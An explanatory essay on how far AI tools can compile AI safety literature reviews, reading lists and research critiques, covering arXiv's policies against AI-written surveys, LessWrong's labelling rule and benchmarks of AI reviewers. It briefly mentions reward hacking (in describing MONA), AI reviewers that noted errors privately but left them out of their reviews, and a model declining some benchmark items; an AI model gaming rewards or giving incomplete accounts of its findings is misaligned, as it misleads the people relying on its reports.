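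The low recall of deep research tools on broad topics matters less here because a model that is given every post from a forum and every paper by a list of researchers has much less searching to do. It mostly has to judge whether each item belongs. Arb Research's filter made mistakes at that too, but newer models may make fewer than the 2025 models it used, and having a model read 3,300 abstracts twice costs very little.

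Choosing the categories is harder to delegate to a model. The team tried having a model revise their taxonomy to fit the papers they had collected, and tried automated clustering, which groups texts by similarity. They say neither worked very well, but don't give details or name the model. This is weak evidence about current models, particularly since the models in TaxoBench matched the published experts' groupings about as closely as other people did.

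Still, the review's categories depend on more than similarity of subject. In 2025 the team replaced its top-level split between "control" and "understanding" with one between black-box work, which studies a model through its behaviour, and white-box work, which examines its internals. The team also created a section for research that starts from many interacting agents rather than a single AI, and let papers appear in several places. For example, MONA, a training method meant to stop models from planning multi-step tricks to earn reward, appears both under using AI to solve alignment and under "mild optimisation", which tries to keep AI from pursuing any goal to extremes. A model could propose each of these choices, but deciding which ones help a researcher understand the field requires a view of what researchers are currently confused about, and that changes from year to year. The team expects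 to change the taxonomy again.

Readers often dispute the categories, whether people or language models assign them. One reader of the Claude database thought that its category for adversarial robustness, which concerns attacks designed to make a model misbehave, should distinguish between types of attack. Readers also questioned the categories in *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, an earlier survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The IAPS team explained that GPT-4o had suggested a category for each paper and that people had then reviewed the suggestions and changed some. The team conceded that some papers fit several categories, and asked a reader for links to Google DeepMind interpretability papers that the survey had missed.

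The Shallow Review gives less evidence about whether models can judge which agendas matter, because it mostly avoids ranking them. It records which agendas have died out and estimates how many people work on the others, but refers readers to the researchers themselves for "actual information". Leech put his own opinions into a separate editorial of about 6,000 words. Two hours would also be too little time for a serious verdict. A commenter on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* had written three opinionated assessments of other people's agendas, and needed about 100 hours for each just to state the disagreements clearly. A model might shorten that work considerably, but writing index entries doesn't test whether it can.

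Corrections from the researchers a review describes are the hardest part to reproduce with an AI tool. The AE Studio reader recognised the false titles immediately because the papers were theirs. Researchers also know about their own unfinished projects, changes of direction and unpublished results, and are more likely to tell a colleague who asks than to answer an automated email. The review's acknowledgements list more than 30 people, including Neel Nanda and Owain Evans, whose work it covers.

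Much of this benefit comes from publishing and maintaining the list, though, and would remain even if a model had written every entry. When someone asks a deep research tool for a private overview, they are usually its only reader and poorly placed to spot its mistakes. A public list has hundreds of readers, and one correction fixes it for everyone who comes later. Anyone could generate and post such a list, as long as somebody then took responsibility for answering the comments.

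### When compiling by hand stops making sense

The team estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year and expects that compiling such a detailed list manually will at some point stop making sense, "even with the help of LLMs". The number of links has grown much faster than the field, from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the team looked harder.

Growth alone doesn't make the list a bad use of time. At 20% a year, the field doubles in just under four years. If the number of entries doubled too, they would take 280 hours instead of 140. But there would be about twice as many researchers to read them, each with more work to keep up with, so the time saved should grow at least as fast as the time spent. The work has also been cheap. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research shallow review of AI safety research* records a grant of $5,000 to update the 2023 edition.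 The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also paid for the 2025 review.

Better AI-generated surveys are more likely to end the Shallow Review. A hand-compiled annual edition is a year out of date by the time the next one appears, while an AI tool can include papers from the week it is used.

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early October 2026, but one covering a full year to the end of November wouldn't be due yet. Leech's *Academic CV* lists the annual review as running from 2023 to the present. In the comments on the 2025 edition, a team member said they were considering updating it in real time instead of once a year. They haven't published a method for this, but daily updates would presumably leave more of the filtering to models, since nobody could do a full manual pass every day.

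### Reading lists

The website *The Guardrail* already gives readers daily updates on AI safety papers. It collects new arXiv papers and uses Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, to pick out and tag the relevant ones. Its maintainer built it to avoid scanning hundreds of abstracts by hand, and says the model catches most relevant papers but makes mistakes. The site also publishes a weekly "Editor's Choice" of ten papers, ranked by significance and novelty.

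Judging whether a paper is relevant is much easier than judging whether a newcomer should spend a weekend on it. Ten papers a week is 520 a year, more than most people will read and far more than a beginner should start with. The Shallow Review is also too long to read, as its team admits, and someone who wants to learn about sparse coding still has to choose among 44 papers.

Reading lists can also go out of date because the reasons for reading the papers on them change. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a post reporting disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, and gave the method a lower priority. The Shallow Review lists the post both among DeepMind's outputs and among the critiques of sparse coding. A newcomer with a list from 2024 could spend weeks on the original papers without learning that a leading team had shifted away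 from the method. These papers may still be worth reading, but the list should now put the negative results next to them.

Short lists are easier to keep current. The maintainer of a six-item list could have a model watch for rebuttals, failed replications and better introductions to the same ideas, then spend an hour every few months deciding whether to change the list. Keeping 800 links current takes far more work, but most of it is work that models do well. An expert's time is therefore better spent on a short list with a reason beside each item than on a long bibliography.

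Even at selection, models have one clear advantage because they can tailor a list to what a reader tells them about their background. A published list has to suit its whole audience, while a chatbot can give a mathematician and an engineer different papers and change the order when one of them gets stuck. For this reason, general lists for beginners will probably lose value first. A list keeps more of its value when it relies on knowledge the model can't look up, such as which papers a mentor has watched 20 students struggle with, or which famous result researchers privately no longer believe.

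## What happens to trust when reviews are cheap to produce

Until a few years ago, a long survey with 200 references was fairly good evidence that somebody had read a lot of papers. It could still be dull or wrong, but few people faked one because that took almost as much work as writing one honestly. Now that a system like DeepSurvey can produce a survey for 47 cents, length, polish and a full reference list no longer show that anyone has read anything. Readers have lost a quick way to guess whether a survey is good, even though the text may be as good as before.

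Singh (2025) recounts that Paul Ginsparg, who founded the preprint server arXiv in 1991, was hiking with his son, who asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, the chatbot produced a professional-looking paper with figures and references but no technical content. It also explained how to submit the paper to arXiv and recommended registering with an institutional email address, because arXiv treats affiliation as a sign of credibility.

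arXiv doesn't do peer review. Volunteer moderators look over the submissions, and a glance used to be enough because authors who didn't know a field usually gave themselves away in the abstract. Ginsparg told Singh that AI-written papers can have a reasonable abstract and reasonable paragraphs, and that the problems appear only when someone tries to follow the logic. Surveys are harder still to check this way, since many have no central argument to follow. The only real check is to read the cited papers, which is the work the survey was supposed to save.

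### A worked example

Suppose researchers publish 100 surveys a year, of which 60 are good and 40 are poor. Then writing a survey becomes almost effortless. Careful authors still produce 60 good surveys a year, but the number of poor ones rises from 40 to 540, so only 10% of surveys are now good. A reader who picks surveys at random now has to open ten on average to find a good one, up from fewer than two.

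Now add a filter, which could be a moderator, a journal or a piece of software. It passes 90% of the good surveys and 10% of the poor ones:

good share = (0.9 × 60) ÷ (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 540) = 54 ÷ 108 = 50%.

The filter makes the odds that a survey is good five times better, but they are still worse than the odds for unfiltered surveys before they became easy to produce. Back then, the same filter would have passed 54 good surveys and four poor ones, so 93% of those it passed would have been good. To get back to 93%, it would have to pass fewer than one in 100 of the poor surveys without rejecting any more of the good ones. Software may struggle to do this, partly because models tend to over-rate fluent writing when they grade critiques.

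Readers can also filter by author. Suppose 20 of the 60 good surveys come from people readers already know and trust. Anyone who reads only those will avoid nearly all the poor surveys but miss 40 good ones. When surveys become easier to produce, a well-known researcher's survey can therefore become more valuable, while an equally good newcomer can find it harder to attract readers.

The example assumes that all 500 new surveys are poor. If half of them were good, 52% of the total would be good, and readers would hardly notice a drop in quality. But they would have 310 good overviews of the same subject when they need perhaps two.

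### Evidence of a flood

*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI-generated surveys are already starting to overwhelm researchers' attention. The title compares this to a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers send a website so many requests that real visitors can't get through. Lin and colleagues collected 10,063 computer science papers posted to arXiv between 2020 and 2024 with words like "survey" or "taxonomy" in the title. The number of these papers rose every year, and faster from around 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. More authors also posted over three surveys in a single month with fewer than two collaborators.

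The surveys also became more alike. In samples of surveys on similar topics, the overlap in references was below 40% before 2022 and above 60% afterwards. A score for how similar their abstracts were in meaning rose from 0.60 in 2022 to 0.84 in 2023, then fell to 0.80. We would expect this if many authors gave similar models similar requests, but it could also happen if the later surveys covered newer topics, which have fewer papers to cite. One of the comparisons also used only ten surveys.

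Lin and colleagues also ran three AI-text detectors on the surveys. The detectors gave quite different scores, but scores from all three rose faster after 2022. The average score from one detector, DeTeCtive, rose by 31% in 2023 and 42% in 2024. It also rose by 23% between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the detector must be picking up something besides chatbots. A high score also doesn't make a survey bad. Lin and colleagues describe faults they found in suspect surveys, such as categories copied from Wikipedia, but they don't estimate how many of the 10,063 surveys were poor, so there is no measured figure to compare with the 540 in the example above.

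*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) compares reviews with other papers, which is a better test of whether reviews are a special problem. It counts position papers as reviews, as arXiv's rules do. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, flagged the titles and abstracts of 43.3% of the computer science reviews posted in 2025 and 23.3% of the other papers. A second method, which uses adjectives to estimate how much of a whole collection is AI-written, gave 28.2% for reviews and 18.9% for other papers.

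Both methods found more AI text in reviews, but the second needed a large correction first. On papers from 2020 to 2022, it had wrongly attributed 13.1% of reviews to language models, compared with 1.9% of other papers, apparently because human-written reviews already read a little like chatbot text. Pangram made no such mistakes on the older papers. But when Elazar and Antoniak gave it the full texts of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58% of them. Many authors may use a model for the abstract and write most of the rest themselves. A detector also can't distinguish someone who read 100 papers and wanted help with their English from someone who read none.

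### What arXiv did

On 31 October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. According to The Decoder, arXiv said that many of the reviews it received were little more than annotated bibliographies, and that it lacked the resources to check quality in depth. The rule wasn't formally new, since such papers had never been an official content type and moderators had accepted them at their own discretion.

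arXiv's rule on reviews is a blunt way to reduce AI-written text. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that about 4,800 computer science reviews and about 26,800 other papers posted in 2025 were AI-generated. The share was higher among reviews, but there are far fewer of them. Elazar and Antoniak suggest that arXiv may have been targeting the kind of paper its moderators think is easiest to generate. That would be a better reason for the rule, although it becomes weaker as models get better at producing ordinary research papers.

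Rejections were rising before the rule and have continued to rise since. In August 2025, arXiv estimated that it rejected about 2% of submissions as the work of AI, paper mills (businesses that mass-produce papers for sale) or both, according to infoDOCKET's *AI content is tainting preprints* (2025). Ginsparg's figures, published by Singh that October, show the overall rejection rate climbing sharply from 2023 after years of stability. He attributes the rise mainly to new submitters. By July 2026, the number of papers held for closer inspection was growing even faster than rejections, according to CERN Courier (2026). Moderators spend time on those papers whether or not they eventually appear.

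Requiring peer review passes much of this work to journals and conferences, which are also flooded with submissions. NeurIPS ran Pangram on the 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track and found that 273 of them, or 28.2%, got the maximum score of 100%, meaning that Pangram detected AI text in every stretch of the paper. In audits, Pangram's false positive rate was below 0.1%, so probably few of the 273 are false positives. The organisers warn that a score of 100% doesn't mean a model wrote every word. Someone still has to read all these papers before arXiv can rely on the outcome of peer review.

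Since May 2026, authors have risked a year's suspension from arXiv if they submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as an invented reference or a chatbot's note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. A moderator flags the paper, the section chair has to confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal (ETV Bharat, 2026). After the suspension, arXiv may require some authors to have their next papers, typically three, peer-reviewed before they submit them.

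This measure comes closest of all arXiv's measures to restoring what a signature used to mean, because it gives every author something to lose. But it may be hard to enforce. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, the research integrity specialist Reese Richardson cites an estimate that papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025 contained nearly 150,000 invented references. He doubts that bans will work on that scale.

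The rule also catches carelessness, which is different from not having read the papers. A survey written by DeepSurvey would probably pass because almost all of its references exist, even though more than a third of the cited claims lack support in those references. The Shallow Review of 2025 was based on wide reading, but one of its entries contains an invented critique, which is the sort of evidence arXiv has in mind.

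arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier, and submissions to its AI section grew more than sixfold in that time. The latest measure, in force since 1 October, limits each person to two submissions per calendar month. The Insider reports that rejected papers count towards the limit and that a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it. A team of four could therefore still submit eight papers a month by taking turns. arXiv calls the limit temporary and says that AI removed the practical ceiling on how much one person could write. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors who submit many weak papers. If he is right, a limit should help more than a detector would, and it doesn't require anyone to guess who wrote the text.

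### What the rules cost newcomers and critics

Every one of these filters rejects some good work, probably mostly from newcomers. Since January 2026, first-time arXiv submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, where an institutional email address used to be enough. Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council at the time, told Jones (2026) that the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish. But skilled junior people who don't know anyone in the field need the same endorsement.

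The peer review rule may also be harder on junior researchers. Doctoral students often write reviews early on, and waiting months for a journal hurts senior researchers less because people will read their drafts anyway. This objection is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect well. Elazar and Antoniak tried to work out which authors the rule affects most, but moved those results to an appendix with strong caveats because a check of 20 author records found errors in nine.

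Elazar and Antoniak find that nearly half the papers in arXiv's "Computers and Society" section are reviews or position papers, compared with about 16% in its AI section, 6% in machine learning and 2% in computer vision. They warn that arXiv could lose half of its "Computers and Society" papers. That is an upper limit, since authors can still post their papers after a journal or conference accepts them. Even so, arXiv could lose a much larger share of its research on AI's effects on society than of its research on making AI work.

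The rule also affects critics, because it covers position papers, which Elazar and Antoniak compare to editorials. A paper arguing that a popular alignment method rests on a mistaken assumption could easily count as a position paper. If the critic runs an experiment to prove the point, arXiv will take the paper as ordinary research, without prior review. Critics who rely on argument alone must now wait for a journal or conference to accept the paper, or post on a forum. Many in AI safety would have chosen a forum anyway, but academics who don't read the forums are less likely to see a critique posted there.

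*Is AI killing scientific reform?* (Hahn, 2026), written after arXiv rejected one of Hahn's submissions, raises another objection, citing evidence that publication decisions are surprisingly poor indicators of scientific quality. Reformers had hoped to replace those decisions with scrutiny by the field after publication. Avasthi (2026) complains that the submission limit ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have. Both describe real drawbacks, but scrutiny after publication depends on readers with time to spare, and a flood of papers that take little effort to produce uses up that time.

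### LessWrong's two policies

LessWrong has the same problem on a smaller scale, and its moderators have tried two solutions. The first, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), let established users write with AI if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result, avoided the typical style of a chatbot and spent at least one minute on every 50 words. At that rate, a 6,000-word survey would take two hours, which is enough time to edit it carefully but far too little to read the literature. First-time writers couldn't use AI text at all.

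The moderators later admitted that the style requirement had amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else. In March 2026 they replaced it with a labelling rule, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Text that a model wrote or substantially revised now has to go in a marked block that names the model, even if a person edited it afterwards. Light AI editing needs no label. A detector automatically rejects posts with too much AI text outside the blocks, and it now covers established users too.

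The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. If an author writes that they are confident of something, a reader can ask why, but the answer is worth little if a model chose the sentence and the author barely noticed it. One moderator cared more that an author who posts a statement also implicitly vouches that it is worth other people's time. A commenter called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work", a computing term for evidence of effort, and thought AI use greatly weakened it.

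For surveys, though, the rule applies to the wrong part of the work. Facts and arguments that a model found need no label as long as a person writes the sentences. Someone could ask a deep research tool for a report, put it into their own words without opening a single paper, and publish it unmarked. One commenter objected to this, saying they cared far more about whether a model had done the research than whether it had written the words. Avasthi's post on arXiv is the opposite case. She says she ranted to Claude, had it organise her complaints into a post, then argued with it and revised the draft. The opinions are clearly her own, but on LessWrong the post would probably have to go in a block.

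Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, objected that the label would lead readers to skip good posts. He often dictates a draft, has Gemini tidy it in his own style and then edits the result. He would rather authors state that they stand behind a text as much as if they had written it. The moderators replied that his posts were fine and that their detector hadn't flagged any of the four he linked to. But they didn't trust people in general to make that judgment, since even respected users often got it wrong.

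Another user defended the same method, saying they were two thirds of the way through a long series of posts and saw no loss of quality. They later reported that the tidied transcripts were "basically useless" to other readers and that they were rewriting everything by hand. They mostly blamed their own dictation for leaving out too much, but they hadn't noticed the problem while the text was fresh.

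One user raised an objection that matters more for AI safety. Someone who uses a model to help produce good alignment research has to do the work and then persuade people to read something that carries the same label as rubbish. The user thought the first hurdle should be enough, and suggested giving people with a good record some kind of credit that they would lose if they abused it. A moderator replied that models couldn't yet do such research easily enough for the second hurdle to matter, and that an expert would have to verify the result anyway and could then write it up or vouch for it.

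The reply works for people who know an expert. Verifying a result takes much longer than writing a few pages about it, so the labelling rule adds little to the total work. But the reply doesn't help an outsider who has a sound result and no expert to vouch for it, like a first-time author on arXiv without an endorser. The proposed credit system wouldn't help either, because an outsider has no record. The credit system would at least let proven users experiment, and moderators could withdraw that privilege much more easily than they can judge every post.

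### A review that people stand behind

The International AI Safety Report 2026 shows how a review can gain trust from the people behind it. It summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 governments and international organisations.

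A deep research tool could produce a readable summary of the same evidence in a few minutes, and could include papers from last week. That might be good enough for a researcher who wants an introduction. But an official who has to brief a minister can't check the evidence themselves, and anyone who dislikes the conclusion can easily dismiss a chatbot's summary. It is harder to dismiss a text that experts with different views and employers have agreed to put their names to. Their agreement is also evidence for its claims, because some of them would have objected to a claim they thought was wrong.

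The contributors' names don't guarantee that every citation is right, since no one can check everything. Getting so many people to agree also takes months. Using AI to draft such a report wouldn't reduce its value much if the same people still checked the text and took responsibility for it.

Few surveys can involve 100 experts, but a single author can also give readers a reason to trust a survey by describing how they wrote it. An author who writes "I read these 12 papers in full, skimmed another 40 and took the rest from a search tool" shows readers which parts to rely on. Anyone could write this without doing the reading, but an author who signs it can expect questions about the 12 papers.

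## How useful models' critiques of research are, compared with human ones

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested whether people notice more faults in a text when a language model points some out. Participants criticised short summaries of stories and articles. Some worked alone, while others could see eight critiques from a model trained on human examples.

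Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted. People working alone found it 27% of the time, and people with the model's help found it 45% of the time. The help also made people more critical of ordinary summaries. They found something wrong with 78% of the model-written ones, compared with 54% without help. Most of the extra faults were minor, but they found more serious ones too.

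The model's help doesn't seem to have made people accept bad objections. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. But everyone was told to read only as much of the original text as they needed, which left plenty for the model to add, so someone who had studied the whole text might have gained less from its help.

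People still wrote more helpful critiques than the model did. A model can therefore help people even when its critiques are worse than theirs. This is easy to forget because most later tests measure models working alone.

### GiveWell's trial

GiveWell, which researches charities and directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to cost-effective programmes, tried AI critiques on its own work in 2025. It described the trial in a forum post four or five months later, by January 2026.

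The method starts with a deep research tool, which summarises recent academic work on a health programme. A second model then gets this summary and GiveWell's analysis, and looks for things GiveWell has missed. Its instructions are to come up with 20 to 30 objections, drop those the report already answers and keep the best 15. They also include questions meant to prompt less obvious objections, such as why people in the affected community would say the programme won't work.

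GiveWell used AI to critique its research on six areas of grantmaking. About 85% of the critiques were either based on misunderstandings of its work or unlikely to affect its conclusions. When it wrote up the trial, GiveWell guessed that the share of relevant critiques had since risen from 15% to about 30%, but it hadn't repeated the trial systematically.

Staff spent about 75 minutes sorting through the output for each programme. If that output contained 15 critiques, the number of minutes per useful one was

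75 ÷ (15 × share that is relevant).

If 15% of the critiques are useful, a batch contains 2.25 useful ones, and finding each takes about 33 minutes of sorting. At 30%, a batch contains 4.5, and finding each takes about 17 minutes, assuming the batch takes just as long to sort. These times don't include investigating the critiques afterwards.

An objection that could redirect a large grant is worth half an hour, unless half an hour of ordinary reading would have turned up something better. When a commenter raised this point, GiveWell replied that it hadn't compared the two rigorously. Its impression was that the method was worthwhile for syphilis treatment and family planning, which GiveWell had studied relatively little, but not for bed nets or vaccinations, which it had studied a lot. For syphilis, for example, the model generated the question of whether patients are reinfected because few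 of their partners are treated, and it found studies that GiveWell didn't know about.

These topics were fairly new to GiveWell, but academics had written plenty about them. An AI safety researcher could expect similar help when borrowing a method from an established field such as statistics. This approach might do worse on a new alignment proposal, because its first stage would find little literature.

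The models also attached precise figures to their objections without a sound basis, such as a 15–25% fall in cost-effectiveness. They were no help in picking out the best of their own critiques. LMCA, a benchmark of expert-rated critiques, tests this separate skill directly.

GiveWell counted three of the critiques as a good sign because it was already planning to look into them and hadn't mentioned them in the documents it gave the model. A reader objected that the model might have seen the same points in its training data, for instance in an old blog comment, and repeated them. GiveWell answered that they weren't in its public writing on those topics either. That rules out the model having repeated GiveWell's own published points, but somebody else could have raised them elsewhere. This possibility matters a lot for predicting how well a model would criticise an idea that nobody has discussed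 before, though not for finding out what is wrong with a report.

### Finding planted errors

GiveWell could count the models' bad critiques but not the good ones they missed. Researchers measure what a reviewer misses by planting errors in papers and counting how many it finds.

Human reviewers have done badly at catching planted flaws, at least at busy conferences. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a planted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. But this result is a poor guide to human critics in general, because conference reviewers have little time for each paper, and someone trying to refute a paper will read it much more closely.

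Models have also missed most planted errors in some tests. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) tested models on 713 errors, each of which undermined a key claim in a peer-reviewed paper. GPT-5, the best model tested, found 39% of them when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best automated reviewer mentioned 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, and three others that ran on a much larger model mentioned 15% to 21%. Sometimes the reviewer recorded an error in its working notes but left it out of the review. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their models, which seemed to recognise more faults than they stated.

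Stronger models with better instructions find far more errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 machine learning papers and 15 astrophysics papers, then tested 12 AI reviewers on them. The errors ranged from typos and slightly wrong numbers to abstracts that contradicted the rest of the paper, and included mistakes in equations and misreported findings from cited papers.

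Each ordinary model worked with two prompts. The short one was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one was 978 lines of detailed instructions. The table gives the share of planted errors that each reviewer found in the machine learning papers.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 29% | 80% | 78% | 69% | 64% |
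| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 13% | 56% | 40% | 67% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 58% | 84% | 78% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 0% | 4% | 11% | 29% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 27% | 58% | 62% | 58% | 51% |
| Skepthical | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 2% |

Skepthical, the team's own system, combines models from three companies, runs code to check numbers and equations, and fetches the papers that an article cites. OpenReviewer-8B is a small open model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. Its output looks like a review but identifies almost none of a paper's problems.

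The long prompt raised Gemini's score from 11% to 51%. Someone who pastes a paper into a chatbot and asks for a review may therefore get a much worse critique than the same model could write.

Reviewers also need to use the tools available to them. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, never opened a cited paper in the astrophysics test, and with the long prompt it caught 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which has to fetch the cited papers, caught 47%. On the machine learning papers, fetching the cited papers made no measurable difference, possibly because the models could already recall that literature well.

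Zubeldia and colleagues also counted false alarms by giving each reviewer clean copies of the papers. Skepthical raised 99 objections to the 15 machine learning papers, and 4% were clearly false. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt raised 69, and nine (13%) were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. On the machine learning papers, 67% of those raised by the stronger systems were false, so an author should check such an objection before rewriting a proof.

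These false alarm rates are not directly comparable to GiveWell's much higher 85%, because this test counts an objection against the reviewer only if it is wrong. GiveWell also rejected objections that were correct but wouldn't have changed its conclusions, and most readers would do the same. A reviewer who listed every typo in a paper could have no false alarms in this test and still waste the author's time.

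The test has other weaknesses. Software and language models did nearly all the scoring, a person checked the results for only one paper, and the team was comparing its own system with others. More importantly, the test doesn't cover missing controls, weak experiments, or whether a result is new or important, and critiques of AI safety research often depend on these.

### Finding flaws in an experiment's design

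*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a badly designed experiment. It takes experiments from papers that did well at leading machine learning conferences, describes each design in about 1,000 words, and adds a second version with one small change that weakens the design. For example, the change might give one method more tuning than its rival, or use a measurement that doesn't fit the claim.

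The model has to pick the sounder of the two versions. It gets each of the 1,858 pairs twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it is right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, up from 43% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Fable 5, another Anthropic model, declined to answer about 8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest.

These scores may understate how well models handle a typical flaw, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that some of the models found easy. Even an excellent judge might not reach 100%, because the labels are imperfect. Graduate-level validators checked a sample, which suggested that about 86% of the pairs were valid. But choosing between two versions is much easier than criticising a real paper, which doesn't come with a sound version for comparison.

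Models sometimes chose the flawed design because it was more specific or followed common practice, according to their explanations. In one case, the flawed design gave the method information it shouldn't have had, and the model chose that design because it openly disclosed this. A critic that favors common practice could do harm in AI safety, where that practice is often only a few years old and may be wrong.

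### AI reviews at real conferences

AAAI, a large AI conference, tried AI reviews on real submissions in late 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human ones. The AI reviews cost less than a dollar each, and the system wrote them all in under a day.

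In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine questions. The largest gap was in spotting technical errors, where AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents also thought AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more than human reviews did and contained more technical errors.

The reviewers and senior committee members saw the two kinds of review as complementary. Among them, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have had trouble catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

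The survey measures opinions, and nobody checked whether the errors were real. Respondents volunteered and knew which review came from an AI. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers did, perhaps partly because they were annoyed with the people who had criticised their papers. The AI reviews also gave no score or recommendation, so authors had less reason to resent them.

*ReviewerToo* (2025) reports that AI reviewers do well at checking facts and covering the literature, but have trouble judging whether a method is new or whether a theoretical contribution matters. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty. But human judgment on such questions is not very consistent. The same paper cites a study of a 2014 conference that attributes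 half the variation in human reviewers' scores to subjectivity.

Two large randomised trials have studied AI in peer review, both as a way of helping human reviewers. Kim and colleagues describe one from 2025, in which reviewers for the conference ICLR received automated feedback on their drafts. 27% of those who got feedback revised their reviews, and assessors who didn't know which reviews had received it found the revised versions more informative.

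In the other trial, at ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a complete ban on language models or a policy allowing limited use. Acceptance rates under the two policies were almost the same, at 27.0% and 26.5%. This is little evidence about the usefulness of machine critiques, because even the looser policy forbade reviewers from asking a model about a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The two groups also behaved more alike than the rules intended, since 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted in an anonymous survey that they had used a model anyway.

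### What human critics of AI safety organisations knew

A peer reviewer, human or machine, usually has only the paper to work from, while critics of whole organisations can draw on much more. In 2023, an anonymous account called Omega published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a series whose authors included one senior and one junior AI safety researcher. The first post criticised Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on alignment, and the second criticised Conjecture, a London company that had raised about $10 million and grown from four employees to at least 22.

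The Redwood post took its authors at least 50 hours, according to Omega. It argued that Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers, and described how the organization had grown quickly, changed its research plans several times and lost around ten people. A commenter on *Critiques of Redwood Research* complained that it proposed no remedies, then listed three. The Conjecture post followed most of its criticisms with a suggestion.

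The critics said that over 90% of the Conjecture post came from public information and their own impressions. A model could have read the public information. But the critics had also spoken to people who had dealt with Conjecture, and they reported complaints that it described its priorities differently to investors and to safety funders. Because these sources had asked for confidentiality, the critics gave no names and few details. People who ask for confidentiality are unlikely to share such complaints with a chatbot, although a critic could use one to compare their accounts.

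Private information also makes a critique harder to check. One commenter had talked to current and former Conjecture staff, who said the company had been open with investors about its safety aims. Readers had to decide which set of unnamed sources to believe.

Conjecture saw a draft of the post and called it a "hit piece". It refused to answer line by line and accused the critics of using confidential discussions from a fundraising round. The critics denied that most of the post came from those discussions, but removed one reference and some details about growth plans. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak, as it had already said publicly. It also complained that the post ignored its current direction, and the critics answered that the company had published very little about that direction.

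Replies improved the post. After a commenter objected that advising people not to work at Conjecture was overconfident, the critics made the advice more precise and described who might do well there. The commenter came to think the advice was acceptable but should have been worded differently.

Some of the critics' mistakes were easy to check. They wrote that Redwood had received much more money than any other nonprofit lab funded by Open Philanthropy. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, 50% more than the figure the post gave for Redwood. A model with web search might have caught this error before publication. Omega later wrote that outside readers would have caught some of the post's problems, and planned to use such readers in future.

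A mistake about which research matters is harder to catch. The critics judged Conjecture's early work by three posts that its leaders had been excited about, and concluded that the posts had limited impact. They mentioned its work on sparse autoencoders only in passing. The commenter who had talked to staff said that this work had already led several independent researchers to change direction, and sparse coding later grew into the sizeable agenda that the Shallow Review describes. A model reading the same posts in 2023 would probably have had no better way than the critics to know that many researchers would take up this work, though its popularity doesn't make it valuable.

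Commenters also disagreed about how to judge a young lab that tries many ideas hoping that one succeeds. One side thought it unfair to criticise such a lab for lacking results, while the other asked what else outsiders could judge it by. Neither more private information nor a better model would settle that dispute.

### Critiques written from the papers alone

Many human critics have no inside knowledge. In December 2023, the website AI-Plans held a contest with prizes for critiques of alignment papers. The judges did not see the contestants' names when they read the entries.

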